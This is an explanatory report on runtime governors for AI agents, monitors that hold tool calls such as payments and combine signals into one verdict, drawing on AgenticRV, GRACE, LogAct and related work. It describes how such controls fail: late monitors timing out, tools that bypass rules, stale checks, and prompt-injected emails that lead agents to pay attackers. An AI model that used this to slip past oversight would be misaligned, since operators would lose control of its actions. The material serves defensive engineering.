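# Runtime governors for AI systems: combining independent monitors into one decision

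## What is a runtime governor, and what is it for?

A runtime governor is a software component that decides, while an AI system is in use, whether an action the system proposes may go ahead. Separate services do most of the inspection and publish their findings, which the governor combines into one decision. The design is mostly for agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake can take effect immediately, for example by sending money to the wrong account.

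An agent acts through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names a function and the values to run it with ("make payment", an amount, an account number), and the surrounding software reads and executes it. A governor works between the request and its execution. At the enforcement point, the software holds the tool call until a decision arrives, then releases or stops it. A monitor is any service that examines some part of the system's activity, and may be a rule checker, a statistical detector or another language model. It publishes signals, such as a score, a flag or a recommendation to stop the action. Signals travel over an event bus, a shared channel on which components publish messages and receive the kinds they subscribe to, so a publisher doesn't have to specify recipients. The governor collects the signals and returns a verdict, such as allow, block or ask a human.

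Engineers have not settled on these names. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a system of this kind for agents, and calls its governor a decision manager.

### A payment to a changed account

Suppose a company has an accounts agent that reads invoices and pays them. An invoice for €18,000 arrives from a supplier that the company has paid every month for three years. In the covering email, the sender says the supplier has changed banks and asks for payment the same day. The agent proposes a tool call to pay €18,000 to the new account. The request may be routine, since suppliers do change banks, but it also fits a common invoice fraud in which an impostor writes in the supplier's name and gives his own account number.

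The enforcement point holds the payment, and a notice of it goes out on the event bus. The rule checker compares the payment with the company's written rules and publishes a pass, because the amount is below the agent's limit of €25,000 and the supplier is on the approved list. The content classifier, a model trained to recognise fraudulent text, reads the email and publishes a score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector of unusual behaviour compares the payment with the agent's earlier ones. The amount and date are ordinary, but the agent has never paid this account before, so the detector publishes 0.4.

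The governor now has a pass, a 0.7 and a 0.4, and must send the enforcement point one verdict. The verdict depends on the governor's combining rule, which turns several signals into one. None of the three signals shows whether the supplier really moved its account. A phone call to the supplier's old number probably would, which is a good reason to include "ask a human" among the possible verdicts.

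### Why keep the monitors apart from the governor?

One reason to combine monitors is that different faults show up in different data. Ferrando's example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, applies a fix and sends a report to an outside party. One monitor checks the order of events, requiring an approval and a recent checkpoint before the fix. Another checks the report's content and destination. Ferrando ran both monitors on an agent built with LangGraph, a software library for agents, then ran the system with parts removed. He found that the requirements he had chosen needed both monitors. Because he picked requirements of two different kinds, the test demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often real deployments need several monitors.

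Ferrando also gives an exact condition for when one monitor's view is enough. Write τ and τ′ for two possible histories of the system, obs(τ) for the part of a history that reaches the monitor, and b(τ) for the correct answer to the question the monitor has to settle. The view is sufficient if, for every pair of histories that can occur,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

If two histories give the monitor the same input, the correct answer must be the same for both. The rule checker in the payment example fails this test when the question is whether the account really belongs to the supplier. It receives an amount and a supplier's name, which are identical whether the supplier changed banks or an impostor wrote the email. Better rules over the same two fields would not help, and rejecting every such payment would also stop the honest ones.

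One large filter that received everything might satisfy the condition, but it would have practical drawbacks. Checking the order of events, judging the tone of an email and spotting a departure from habit require different techniques, and a team that is good at one may be poor at the others. A single filter also needs access to all the data, whereas separate monitors can work with less. Ferrando points out that a monitor checking for prior approval can receive a trusted yes or no without seeing the credential behind it.

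Separate monitors are also easier to replace. AgenticRV translates every monitor's output into a common vocabulary, such as permit, reject, inconclusive or error. The decision manager may use only these translated values and some shared control data, such as whether the monitor is mandatory and whether it answered in time. Ferrando proves that if a new monitor produces the same translated responses as the old one, the final decision stays the same, even if the new monitor works differently inside. So the company can replace its content classifier with one built in a different way without rewriting the governor.

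The theorem ensures that changing a monitor can affect decisions only through a small, visible interface. However, even a replacement that gives the same answers breaks the theorem's condition if it misses its deadline. Companies usually replace a classifier because they want different answers in some cases, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the decisions in those cases.

Independent monitors also make auditing easier. A fraud specialist can test the content classifier on last year's emails while a lawyer reads the list of rules, and neither has to understand the other's component. AgenticRV can record events and later replay them to a fresh monitor without triggering live interventions, so an auditor can see how the monitor would have responded to a known incident.

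Separate monitors add overhead, and the more there are, the more messages can go missing. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) deals with robots whose designers have drawn trees of the faults and attacks that could lead to a failure. It lists three ways to divide the work: one monitor for each tree, one for each branch, or one for faults and another for attacks. For systems with several trees, it favours one monitor per tree to limit overhead.

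The other alternative is to put the checks inside the agent. A developer can write "never pay an unconfirmed account" into the model's instructions, but the same model that read the fraudulent email must then apply the instruction. If the email leads it to treat the account as confirmed by the finance department, it will report a confirmation. Ferrando remarks that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. Checks in the agent's ordinary program code are more reliable, and for one small agent with two fixed rules they are probably enough. They become awkward when a company runs a dozen agents and has to change the same rule in each one's code. Developers can also train the model to behave well, which changes its tendencies but adds no check between a tool call and its effect.

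### Where the design came from

The name comes from military robotics. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) built a prototype for armed robots, described in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, and named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. Their component sits between the software that chooses the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. When the chosen behaviour is lethal, one process turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and posts them on a shared "evidence blackboard". A second process tests these statements against the active constraints, checking that no prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement applies and that at least one obligation to engage does. If either test fails, the governor suppresses the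 attack and reports the failed constraint to the planning system. If both succeed, it then searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage.

In one simulated scenario, a drone finds enemy troops at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it has permission to attack. Its controller orders an attack, but the governor stops it because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

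The prototype ran only in simulation, with hypothetical figures for the weapons, and it assumed that the robot could tell combatants from civilians accurately enough. The governor's decisions depend mostly on that assumption, because it reasons only about the statements on its blackboard. In an earlier technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". When the science writer Paul Hyman asked whether the US Department of Defense meant to use the architecture, Arkin replied that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback. He told Robohub that his group had since developed an "intervening" ethical governor for health care.

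The split between deciding and enforcing comes from access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may use what. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) describes a way for network operators to set policies on who can reserve bandwidth. A policy enforcement point in the router sends each request to a policy decision point, usually on another machine, and accepts or denies the request according to the answer. It must send the request even when it carries no policy information, because otherwise anyone could avoid the check by leaving the fields blank. The framework also includes a simple form of combining, in which the router may reach a partial result locally and the decision point merges it with its own result to make the final decision.

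The standards body OASIS later wrote both terms into a general language for access rules. The glossary of *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) matches them to the "access decision function" and "access enforcement function" of an ISO standard. It also includes a policy information point, which supplies facts for the decision. An information point resembles a monitor, but it typically supplies a fact (this user is a manager) rather than a monitor's assessment (this email looks fraudulent).

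The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Zero Trust Architecture* comes closer still to a governor that combines signals. Its policy engine takes in the organisation's rules and reports from outside sources, such as services that track the state of devices or current threats. The engine makes and logs one decision, which other components carry out. The document compares enforcement to an airport security checkpoint, where everyone who has passed through is treated as trusted and the checkpoint can apply no further rules to them. The accounts agent's enforcement point has the same limit, because a late signal from the content classifier cannot stop a payment once the bank has the instruction.

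Runtime verification, a third line of work, checks a system's behaviour against a formally stated property while the system runs. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with model checking, which analyses every possible execution in advance and quickly becomes infeasible for large systems. Runtime verification checks only whether the sequence of events so far fits the property, which takes time polynomial in the length of the sequence. The result is yes, no, or not enough information yet. This takes less computation than model checking, but the engineer learns nothing about executions that have not happened.

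ROSMonitoring, the framework that their paper extends, applies this to robots running the Robot Operating System. Such a robot's software consists of many small programs that publish messages on named topics and subscribe to the topics they need. ROSMonitoring adds a program that intercepts chosen messages and passes them to a separate checker, called the oracle. Its developers call the intercepting program the monitor, but in this report's terms the oracle would be the monitor and the interceptor would be closer to an enforcement point. Because the oracle is separate, users can change the formal language in which properties are written without changing the interceptor.

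In logging mode, ROSMonitoring publishes a warning about a bad message but still lets the message reach its destination. In filtering mode it withholds the message, which works only because the developers have routed the traffic through the monitor. A subscriber that only receives a copy of a message cannot stop the original. In the payment example, three excellent monitors on an event bus cannot stop a payment unless the tool call has to wait for their decision. Ferrando, a co-author of the 2024 paper, makes the same distinction in AgenticRV, where some events only report activity and others hold an operation until the decision arrives.

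### GRACE: separating norms from means

Arkin's governor tests an action after another component has chosen it. In their 2026 conference paper, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues apply norms earlier. GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment) addresses what they call the flattening problem. A typical agent uses a single function to map its internal state to its next action, and that function has to handle the agent's goals, the norms it should respect and any conflict between them. As a result, nobody can see the grounds on which the agent acted, people affected by a decision can't contest a particular part of it, and a tester has to verify the whole function at once.

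GRACE splits the function into steps. A moral module uses explicit logical reasoning to derive the permissible types of action from the situation. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, picks a concrete action that serves its goal within those types. A guard checks that the action falls under a permissible type and blocks it if not. A moral advisor, either a person or a committee, stands outside these steps and can correct the system case by case and give reasons.

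The worked example is an AI therapist. Its moral module begins with two default rules: protect private data, and follow the patient's express wishes. A patient writes that she is going to the park and will hurt herself. The privacy rule covers her location, so the system does nothing. The advisor objects that the system should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the moral module adds a rule requiring such reports, which outranks the privacy rule. Later the patient sends the same message but asks the system not to intervene. The duty to report conflicts with the rule about her wishes, and neither rule outranks the other. The moral module passes on both options as permissible, and the decision-making module chooses between them. If it chooses to report and proposes to dial a number, the guard can reject the call if the number does not belong to an emergency service.

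In the unranked conflict, the flexible, learned module can estimate how real the danger is, which Jahn and colleagues present as an advantage. But this also means that in a hard case the moral choice goes back to the component that GRACE set out to keep separate from moral reasoning, at least until an advisor supplies a ranking. How often this would happen in practice is unknown. The paper illustrates the concept with cases and points to two earlier proof-of-concept implementations, but GRACE's reliability, how much computing it needs and advice from real human overseers have yet to be tested.

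GRACE also has a different aim from a governor that combines independent monitors. It has a single source of norms and is designed mainly so that people can inspect and correct the reasoning. The two designs are compatible because Jahn and colleagues leave the guard's internal design open. A guard could subscribe to the same three monitors as the accounts system and combine their signals.

### What the term covers

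*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) uses "runtime governance" to mean a continuous process that supervises AI systems across a whole enterprise, before, during and after they run. This report uses the term more narrowly, in a sense closer to *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), in which a series of checks feeds one final decision to allow or block an agent's action. The checks include an emergency stop, rules for the field of work, and a test that blocks the action if behaviour has drifted too far from a reference. Other stages only update the system's estimates and do not affect the current decision.

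One verdict may still need to be enforced in several places. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which one component decides on each proposed action, four separate layers carry out the decision, and a single record links the decision to what each layer did. The payment system might act on one verdict by blocking the transfer in one place and withdrawing the agent's access to the bank in another.

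Such a system treats law and company policy only as conditions to test. For instance, one of the checks in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* concerns the EU AI Act's provisions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for trying out AI systems. A rule checker can apply a €25,000 limit to every payment the agent proposes, but the company's managers and the courts have to decide whether that limit is sensible and who bears the loss if the money goes to an impostor anyway.

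## How does a proposed action become one verdict?

In AgenticRV, Ferrando's system for agents, software holds each controlled action and turns it into a standard event. Each monitor receives a filtered version of the event and returns an answer. AgenticRV translates the answers into a common vocabulary, and the decision manager uses them to pick a reaction. The software holding the action then applies and records the reaction.

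For example, his incident-response agent has repaired a fault and proposes to send a report to an outside party. The report contains a secret key, but the application's code has wrongly classified the text as harmless. The agent has two monitors. The temporal monitor uses a program called Reelay to check the order of events, and the report monitor reads the report's text and destination.

### Turning the action into an event

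AgenticRV connects to other software through adapters. The agent runs on LangGraph, and the LangGraph adapter wraps its tools, so a call to the report-sending tool reaches the adapter first. The adapter holds the call and emits an event with an identifier, the adapter's name, the kind of event, a timestamp and an open set of data fields. These fields contain what the source can supply, such as the tool's name, the task it belongs to, and whether the tool is about to run or has finished.

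Two other adapters cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between agents. Events from all three adapters have the same outer form, although their contents differ, so a monitor needs no framework-specific code. A central layer numbers the events and keeps a queue for each monitor, which processes its events in order of delivery.

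Someone still has to define which tool calls count as payments, approvals or deletions, and mistakes here affect every monitor. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs from public benchmarks through a checker for rules about past events. They sorted tool calls by matching words in the tools' names. They treated "ack" as a marker for approval, but it also appears in the names of unrelated Slack tools, and their program mistook some read-only tools for approvals or financial actions. When they corrected these errors without changing the rules, the detection rate on successful attacks in one benchmark rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

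*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, identifies a less visible problem in a similar design for military planning agents. The design combines the results of three different monitors on one event stream into one verdict. One tool call can make several facts true at once, such as a record acquiring a location and a channel to a partner opening. If the event layer sends these facts to a monitor as successive steps, the monitor miscounts elapsed time and evaluates every rule with a time limit incorrectly, without any error message. The team's event layer therefore puts all the facts from one call at a single point in time.

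### What each monitor receives

For each monitor, a developer specifies which kinds of event it subscribes to, which fields it may receive, and how to convert those fields into its input. In the incident-response application, the temporal monitor receives 17 fields from LangGraph tool events, and its configuration excludes four raw fields. A short piece of code reduces the 17 fields to true-or-false statements. For the report with the secret key, Reelay receives the statements that the agent is attempting to send a report and that the report is not secret. The report monitor receives the report's destination and full text, but no information about earlier approvals.

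The temporal monitor's view fails Ferrando's sufficiency condition here, because a harmless report and the misclassified one produce identical input but require different answers. The report monitor's view satisfies the condition for deciding whether the text contains the key.

Filtering can also distort time. The temporal rule in Ferrando's tests has two parts, which must both hold at each step *i*:

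remediateᵢ ⇒ (O≤6 approval ∧ O≤3 checkpoint)ᵢ

reportᵢ ⇒ ¬secretᵢ

"Remediate" means an attempt to apply the fix, and O≤6 means "now or at some point within the last six steps". So a fix requires an approval at most six steps old and a checkpoint at most three steps old, and a report must not be secret. Each held attempt and each tool call that completes successfully counts as one step. If an engineer stops sending diagnostic events to the monitor to save work, fewer steps separate the approval from the fix, and an approval that would have been too old can satisfy the rule. A change to a monitor's subscriptions therefore needs the same review as a change to its rules.

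A monitor that sees only the current action often lacks the information it needs. In their benchmark study, Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs from AgentDojo, a collection of tests in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. In both runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money, and a monitor could not tell the runs apart from the payment call alone. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the lookup shows that the user has dealt with the supplier's account before. In the attacked run, the account number appears only in the text of an email.

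So they wrote a rule that flags a payment only if the recipient is missing from earlier account data, and compared it with a rule that flags every payment lacking an approval (in practice every payment, since the records contain no approvals). In banking runs recorded from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the narrower rule reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs, so the narrower rule flagged just five fewer. Across all the models in the collection, it cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs. It would not settle the €18,000 invoice, though, because an honest change of bank also puts an unknown account on the invoice.

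Monitors of this kind depend on what the events record, and existing data records little of what they need. None of the three benchmarks in the study had real timestamps, and none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval. The user in AgentDojo sends only one message, at the start, and so can't approve an action the agent proposes later. τ-bench is a set of customer-service tasks that require confirmation, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

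Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event carry twelve fields: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and how far to trust the origin. The fields about origin matter because an attacker who can write to the history a monitor relies on can make a new account look familiar.

### From several answers to one reaction

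For the report with the secret key, Reelay returns "satisfied" and the report monitor returns "secret_content". AgenticRV translates these into permit and reject, and keeps the original outputs for auditors. Each translation comes with control data, including the monitor's priority and the reactions it may trigger. AgenticRV includes three rules for combining the translated outputs, and a separate policy covers missing or late ones. In Ferrando's tests, one rejection from a mandatory monitor is enough to block an action, so the verdict on the report is block.

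The decision manager can choose only a reaction that the adapter supports at that point. Where AgenticRV can hold an operation, the options are to allow, log, block or replace it. The adapter then carries out the choice. For example, it blocks a LangGraph tool by not running the function and an MCP request by not forwarding it. It then emits another event recording what it did and the outcome.

Swapping monitors is guaranteed not to change decisions, because a deterministic policy returns the same output for the same input. Ferrando also checked the code by changing the monitor's original answer behind each of the four common verdicts, and the reaction never changed. The guarantee is easy to lose by accident. If a company wrote a special case that called the security team whenever the answer was "secret_content", a replacement monitor with different wording would silently disable it.

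Other designs use a different common vocabulary. In their military study, Kekatos and colleagues use four values: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The "presumably" values mark judgements that came from a heuristic, in this case a list of suspicious words. An operator can set whether a presumed violation blocks the action or goes to a human. AgenticRV's "inconclusive" could also mark a doubtful case, but it does not indicate whether the result was closer to satisfied or violated.

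### Actions that the governor can hold

The adapter can hold only some of an agent's actions until the verdict, and it merely reports the rest. In LangGraph, AgenticRV can hold an invocation of the whole workflow, an explicit change to its state, or a call to a tool that the developer has wrapped. It can only observe the model's output, the route the workflow takes and the completion of a step. With A2A, it can hold an outgoing message or task request, but status updates from the other agent arrive after the fact. The developer chooses whether the adapter holds MCP requests or only reports them. If it only reports them, even an event labelled "before" gives no control over the request.

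Monitors can likewise be synchronous or asynchronous. A synchronous monitor must return a result before the action goes ahead. An asynchronous one runs in the background. In AgenticRV, its result can't change a decision already made, but it can still raise an alarm or help with later actions.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) gives a finer classification, dividing actions into four types by what a monitor can do about them. A monitor can both insert and suppress a controllable action, such as opening a file. It can suppress a suppressible action but not insert one, and it can insert an insertable action, such as a delay, but not suppress it. It can only observe the fourth type. The paper classes sending an email as suppressible. A monitor can stop an email from leaving but, as earlier researchers quoted in the paper observed, it can't pretend to send one,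 wait for the reply and then decide whether to undo it. The same goes for the €18,000 payment. The supplier's reaction would be the best evidence, but it would come only after the payment had been made.

Developers using commercial tools face the same choice. In Claude Code, a coding agent, a check that runs before a tool call can block it. Anthropic's documentation warns that checks running in the background can't, because the action has already completed. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, describes checks on user input that run alongside the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have used tools by the time a check fails. Developers can instead make the check finish before the agent starts, which OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high. It also advises placing validation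 next to the tool that causes the effect.

### When does blocking prevent harm?

Ferrando proves that no unsafe effect can occur if four conditions hold:

1. Every effect passes through a point where AgenticRV holds it.
2. The system handles decisions and effects one at a time, so the check uses what has really happened so far.
3. Some mandatory synchronous monitor rejects every action that would be unsafe.
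4. A rejection or a failure stops the action, and the adapter carries out the block correctly.

Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far, x the pending effect, and L the set of safe sequences. Every beginning of a safe sequence must itself be safe, so a later action can't make up for a harmful one. L contains the empty sequence, so u is safe before the agent has done anything. If the system blocks x, u stays the same. If it releases x, the longer sequence ux must be in L, because otherwise a monitor would have rejected x and the adapter would have stopped it. The same argument applies to each later effect.

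Nearly all of the difficulty is in meeting the theorem's conditions. The third assumes that the monitors never miss an unsafe action. A developer can meet it for a rule like "no fix without a checkpoint in the last three steps", at least if the events are right. A classifier that returns 0.7 for the supplier's email isn't guaranteed to catch every fraud, and no one can build a monitor that is. The theorem is still useful for the accounts agent because it narrows down how harm can get through: some route avoids the check, two actions overlap, the monitors miss something, or the block fails.

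In practice, actions can bypass the check. In one experiment in the military study, Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could place a record in a restricted location without triggering the location rule. They conclude that complete enforcement depends on the set of tools as well as the rules.

Overlapping actions can together exceed a limit that each would meet alone. Suppose the accounts agent has a daily limit of €30,000 and proposes two payments of €18,000 in quick succession. If the monitors check both before either has gone through, they find nothing spent each time and pass both, and €36,000 leaves the account. To prevent this, the system has to check and release each payment as one indivisible operation, or reserve the money when it makes the check. Numbering the events correctly doesn't prevent the overspend. Ferrando's experiments used one request at a time, so they don't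 test overlapping actions.

Kekatos and colleagues' military system first does a trial run of each proposed call on a copy of its world model. The monitors examine the result, the system undoes the change, and it commits the call only if the combined verdict allows it, so a refused call never changes the real state. This lets monitors judge an action by its consequences, such as a newly opened path to a partner's computers, but it needs a model accurate enough to predict them. Such copies were available because the environment was a simulation, whereas the accounts agent has no copy of the bank to test on.

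### After a blocked attempt

Suppose the incident-response agent tries to apply a fix without approval, and the adapter blocks it. A monitor with the rule "the agent never makes an unapproved request" correctly reports a violation from then on, because the agent did make the request. But if the company's policy blocks every action while any monitor reports a violation, the agent can do nothing more, even with approval. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour and notes that it provides no evidence that the later requests are unsafe.

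*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) contrasts two ways of responding when a program is about to break a rule. Truncation automata terminate the program, while suppression automata drop the offending action and let the program continue.

To get the second behaviour, the monitor has to decide only whether this request may go ahead, given the relevant history. AgenticRV keeps a rejected attempt in the audit record but leaves it out of the list of completed effects. The agent can then obtain approval, try again and succeed. A separate audit monitor can retain the old violation, or the company can abandon only the task in which it occurred.

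Resetting the monitor after each rejection would delete other records it needs. For example, if a manager withdrew the agent's approval an hour ago, the reset would erase the record of that withdrawal.

A blocked attempt can still be informative. If the accounts agent has tried three times to pay the impostor, the email has probably misled it, and a company could sensibly have a human review its next few payments. The attempts are on record, so a monitor could count them.

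There is some evidence that agents can still be useful after a refusal. In simulated missions, Kekatos and colleagues tested a planner that did not account for the rules. It reached a forbidden state in most missions without enforcement but in none with it. About four in five of the episodes with a refusal still ended in an acceptable outcome.

### What the tests found

To test whether the two monitors could control one agent together, Ferrando wrote seven fixed sequences of actions and ran them on a real LangGraph workflow, without a language model choosing the actions. One sequence was safe throughout. The other six covered a missing approval, an approval that was too old, a report to an unapproved destination, a secret report, a secret report wrongly classified as harmless, and a secret report followed by a public one. The seven sequences made 34 tool requests in total, six unsafe and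 28 safe. A ledger recorded which actions took effect. Ferrando ran all seven with no monitor, with each monitor alone, and with both.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests executed (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed the unapproved destination and the misclassified report, while the report monitor missed the two approval faults. Both caught the two correctly classified secret reports, so a third of the unsafe requests had a backup check. In the sequences that continued after a rejection, the agent could still send a public report.

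Blocking none of 28 safe requests is less impressive than it sounds, because Ferrando chose both the requests and the rules. The report monitor looked for one fixed piece of text, "INTERNAL_API_KEY=", which he describes as a stand-in for a real content rule. A detector for arbitrary secrets would have to distinguish real keys from harmless text that resembles them. Ferrando also connected a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, to the workflow, and it completed one run in each of four scenarios as intended. He doesn't claim an error rate from these four runs, which are too few to provide one.

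The military study found a similar pattern with three monitors, one each for places, timing and text. In its main example, an agent requests the protective marking for a medical aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the free-text part of the cargo list, and then crosses the line. Each call is acceptable by itself, and judging the last one requires all three kinds of information. In each of two military settings, all nine attacks succeeded without enforcement, while none succeeded with all three monitors and a cautious policy, and the system refused no harmless runs. Each monitor alone, and each pair, let a substantial share of the attacks through. The second setting adds little independent support because it used the same rule structures as the first and gave identical results in every configuration.

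Ferrando's other experiment concerns information lost in the filtered view. The agent obtained approval through a LangGraph tool and sent its report through MCP. The rule required the approval and the report to be for the same incident. Seven sequences contained eight reporting requests, six of them unsafe. When AgenticRV had events from both sources, separated by incident, it blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed the two safe ones.

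He then removed the incident's identity from the events that the temporal monitor received. In one sequence, the agent obtained approval for incident A but sent a report on incident B. Without the identity, the monitor could not distinguish this from an approval and report for A, and the unsafe report went out. In another variation, he kept the identity and the same rule but gave the monitor only MCP events. Those events did not include approvals, so the monitor blocked both safe reports.

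This was also a controlled demonstration, and it relied on the application to label each event with the right incident. AgenticRV doesn't separate interleaved tasks automatically, so a company whose agents handle many tasks at once would have to label the events correctly itself.

### What it costs

Each additional monitor takes time while the action waits. Ferrando measured a call to a wrapped tool on an Apple M3 Pro laptop chip:

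| Monitors | Average time per call (milliseconds) |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.17 |

Eight monitors add about 0.87 milliseconds. The first accounts for nearly a third of that because it activates the machinery for sending events and collecting answers, and each further monitor adds less than a tenth of a millisecond. Filtering also takes time. For an event with 256 kilobytes of content, passing on only the header took 0.13 milliseconds more than skipping the event, and passing on everything took 0.25. Writing the audit record added a little under 0.1 milliseconds.

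These figures cover only the time AgenticRV itself takes. The monitors in the timing tests ran in the same process and returned results immediately, and Reelay was not among them. The tests also didn't include monitors on other machines or several requests at once. The accounts agent's content classifier is a trained model that has to process an email before it can publish a score, and the payment would have to wait for that as well.

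## What happens when a message is late or a component fails?

A company's monitors may run on several machines and send their signals over a network, where messages can arrive late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all.

Suppose the accounts agent has proposed the €18,000 payment. The governor has received the rule checker's pass and the 0.4 from the detector of unusual behaviour, but the content classifier's 0.7 hasn't arrived.

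### Late, lost, repeated and reordered messages

The governor can't determine why the score is missing. The classifier may still be processing the email, it may have crashed, or the network may have dropped its message. The governor needs a deadline and a rule for what to do when the deadline passes. In Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, Microsoft gives an outside monitor one second to respond before each tool call. If the monitor doesn't respond in time, the tool runs by default. A classifier that needs 1.2 seconds for a long email would miss the deadline, and the tool would run without its score. An impostor could pad his message to cause this.

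The usual remedy for a lost message is to resend it until the receiver acknowledges it, which is called at-least-once delivery. This produces duplicates when the acknowledgement is lost. Under at-most-once delivery, the sender never resends, so there are no duplicates, but some messages never arrive. Neither is good enough for a payment. If the bank pays the €18,000 and its reply gets lost, resending the request pays another €18,000.

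To get exactly one payment, the receiving software has to recognise repeats. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a governor that does this. It rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, which removes differences such as the order of the fields, and computes a hash *h* of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if the action changes. For a single-use action *A*,

Execute(*A*) ⇔ the verdict is "permit" and *h* is unused.

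Fatmi sent the same request a million times through 64 concurrent workers, and the action never ran twice. He did this on one workstation, so the test doesn't cover a bank that crashes between paying and replying. The fingerprint also has to include the right fields. If the supplier bills €18,000 every month and the request contains only the amount and the account, the second month's payment looks like a repeat of the first and never goes out. Adding the invoice number fixes this.

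Repeated signals can also cause errors in a governor that counts warnings, because it counts one warning sent twice as if it came from two monitors. The governor should count each monitor at most once per action.

Reordering matters when one message cancels another. Suppose a manager approves the payment at 10:00, phones the supplier, learns that the new account is false and withdraws the approval at 10:05. If the withdrawal arrives first, a governor that acts on the last message to arrive will pay the impostor. A shared log stores every message permanently and gives every component the same sequence. But that sequence is the order in which messages reached the log, which may differ from the order in which they were sent, so the withdrawal should also identify the approval it cancels.

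### Signals that go out of date

A signal can arrive promptly and still be wrong by the time the action runs. Suppose the rule checker finds the supplier on the approved list at 9:00, the fraud team removes the supplier at 9:20, and a manager approves the payment at 9:30. The payment then goes out based on a check that is half an hour old. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Asking a human makes this flaw more likely, since people take longer to answer than software.

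*Mind the Gap* (2025) looks for pairs of tools where the first checks something and the second acts on it. A language model labels every ordered pair of the agent's tools as vulnerable or safe. When a vulnerable pair comes up during a run, a monitor can halt the call and alert the user, or the system can combine the two tools into one call so that the agent's model doesn't run between them. According to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these defences and a rewritten prompt together reduced the share of runs with such flaws from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

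*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies a narrower gap in agents that use web browsers, the time between choosing an action and carrying it out. If the page changes after the agent chooses a button, the click can do something different from what a governor approved. The paper reports that this problem was common across ten open-source browser agents.

One remedy is to let verdicts expire. A Faramesh permit can be valid for a limited time, after which the software must request a new verdict. An operator or a policy change can also revoke an unused permit. A short time limit reduces the chance that the facts will change before the permit expires, but doesn't eliminate it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots controlled by language models. The gate rejects an ordinary action if the information about the robot's state is stale.

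The other remedy is to put the check inside the action. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored number that must never fall below zero. A monitor that reads the current value can't safely approve a subtraction, because another program may lower the number first. It can safely approve an instruction that locks the number and subtracts only if enough is left. Similarly, the accounts agent could propose "pay €18,000 only if today's total stays under €30,000". This works for facts that software can test at the moment of payment, but not for whether the supplier's email is honest.

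### LogAct: deciding from a shared log

LogAct, which Balakrishnan and colleagues built at Meta, runs the whole decision through a shared log. Each agent has its own log, called the AgentBus, and an action takes four steps:

1. The Driver sends the conversation to the language model and appends the model's reply to the log, together with the action it proposes, called an intention.
2. Voters read the intention, check it and append their votes.
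3. The Decider reads the votes. Once it has the votes its policy requires, it appends a commit or an abort.
4. The Executor carries out an intention only after reading a commit for it, then appends the result. The Driver passes the result to the model, and the cycle starts again. After an abort, the Driver goes straight back to the model.

The Voters are monitors and the Decider is the governor. The Executor combines the enforcement point with the software that performs the action. For the accounts agent, the log might contain the proposed payment at position 101, a vote for it from the rule checker at 102, a vote against it from the content classifier at 103, and an abort at 104. If the policy requires the classifier's vote and it never arrives, the payment waits because there is no commit.

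Every entry has a type, and each component may write and read only certain types:

| Entry | Who appends it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Message from outside | Users and other agents | Driver |
| Intention | Driver | Voters |
| Vote | Voters | Decider, optionally other Voters |
| Commit | Decider | Executor |
| Abort | Decider | Driver |
| Result | Executor | Driver |
| Policy | Administrators | All components |

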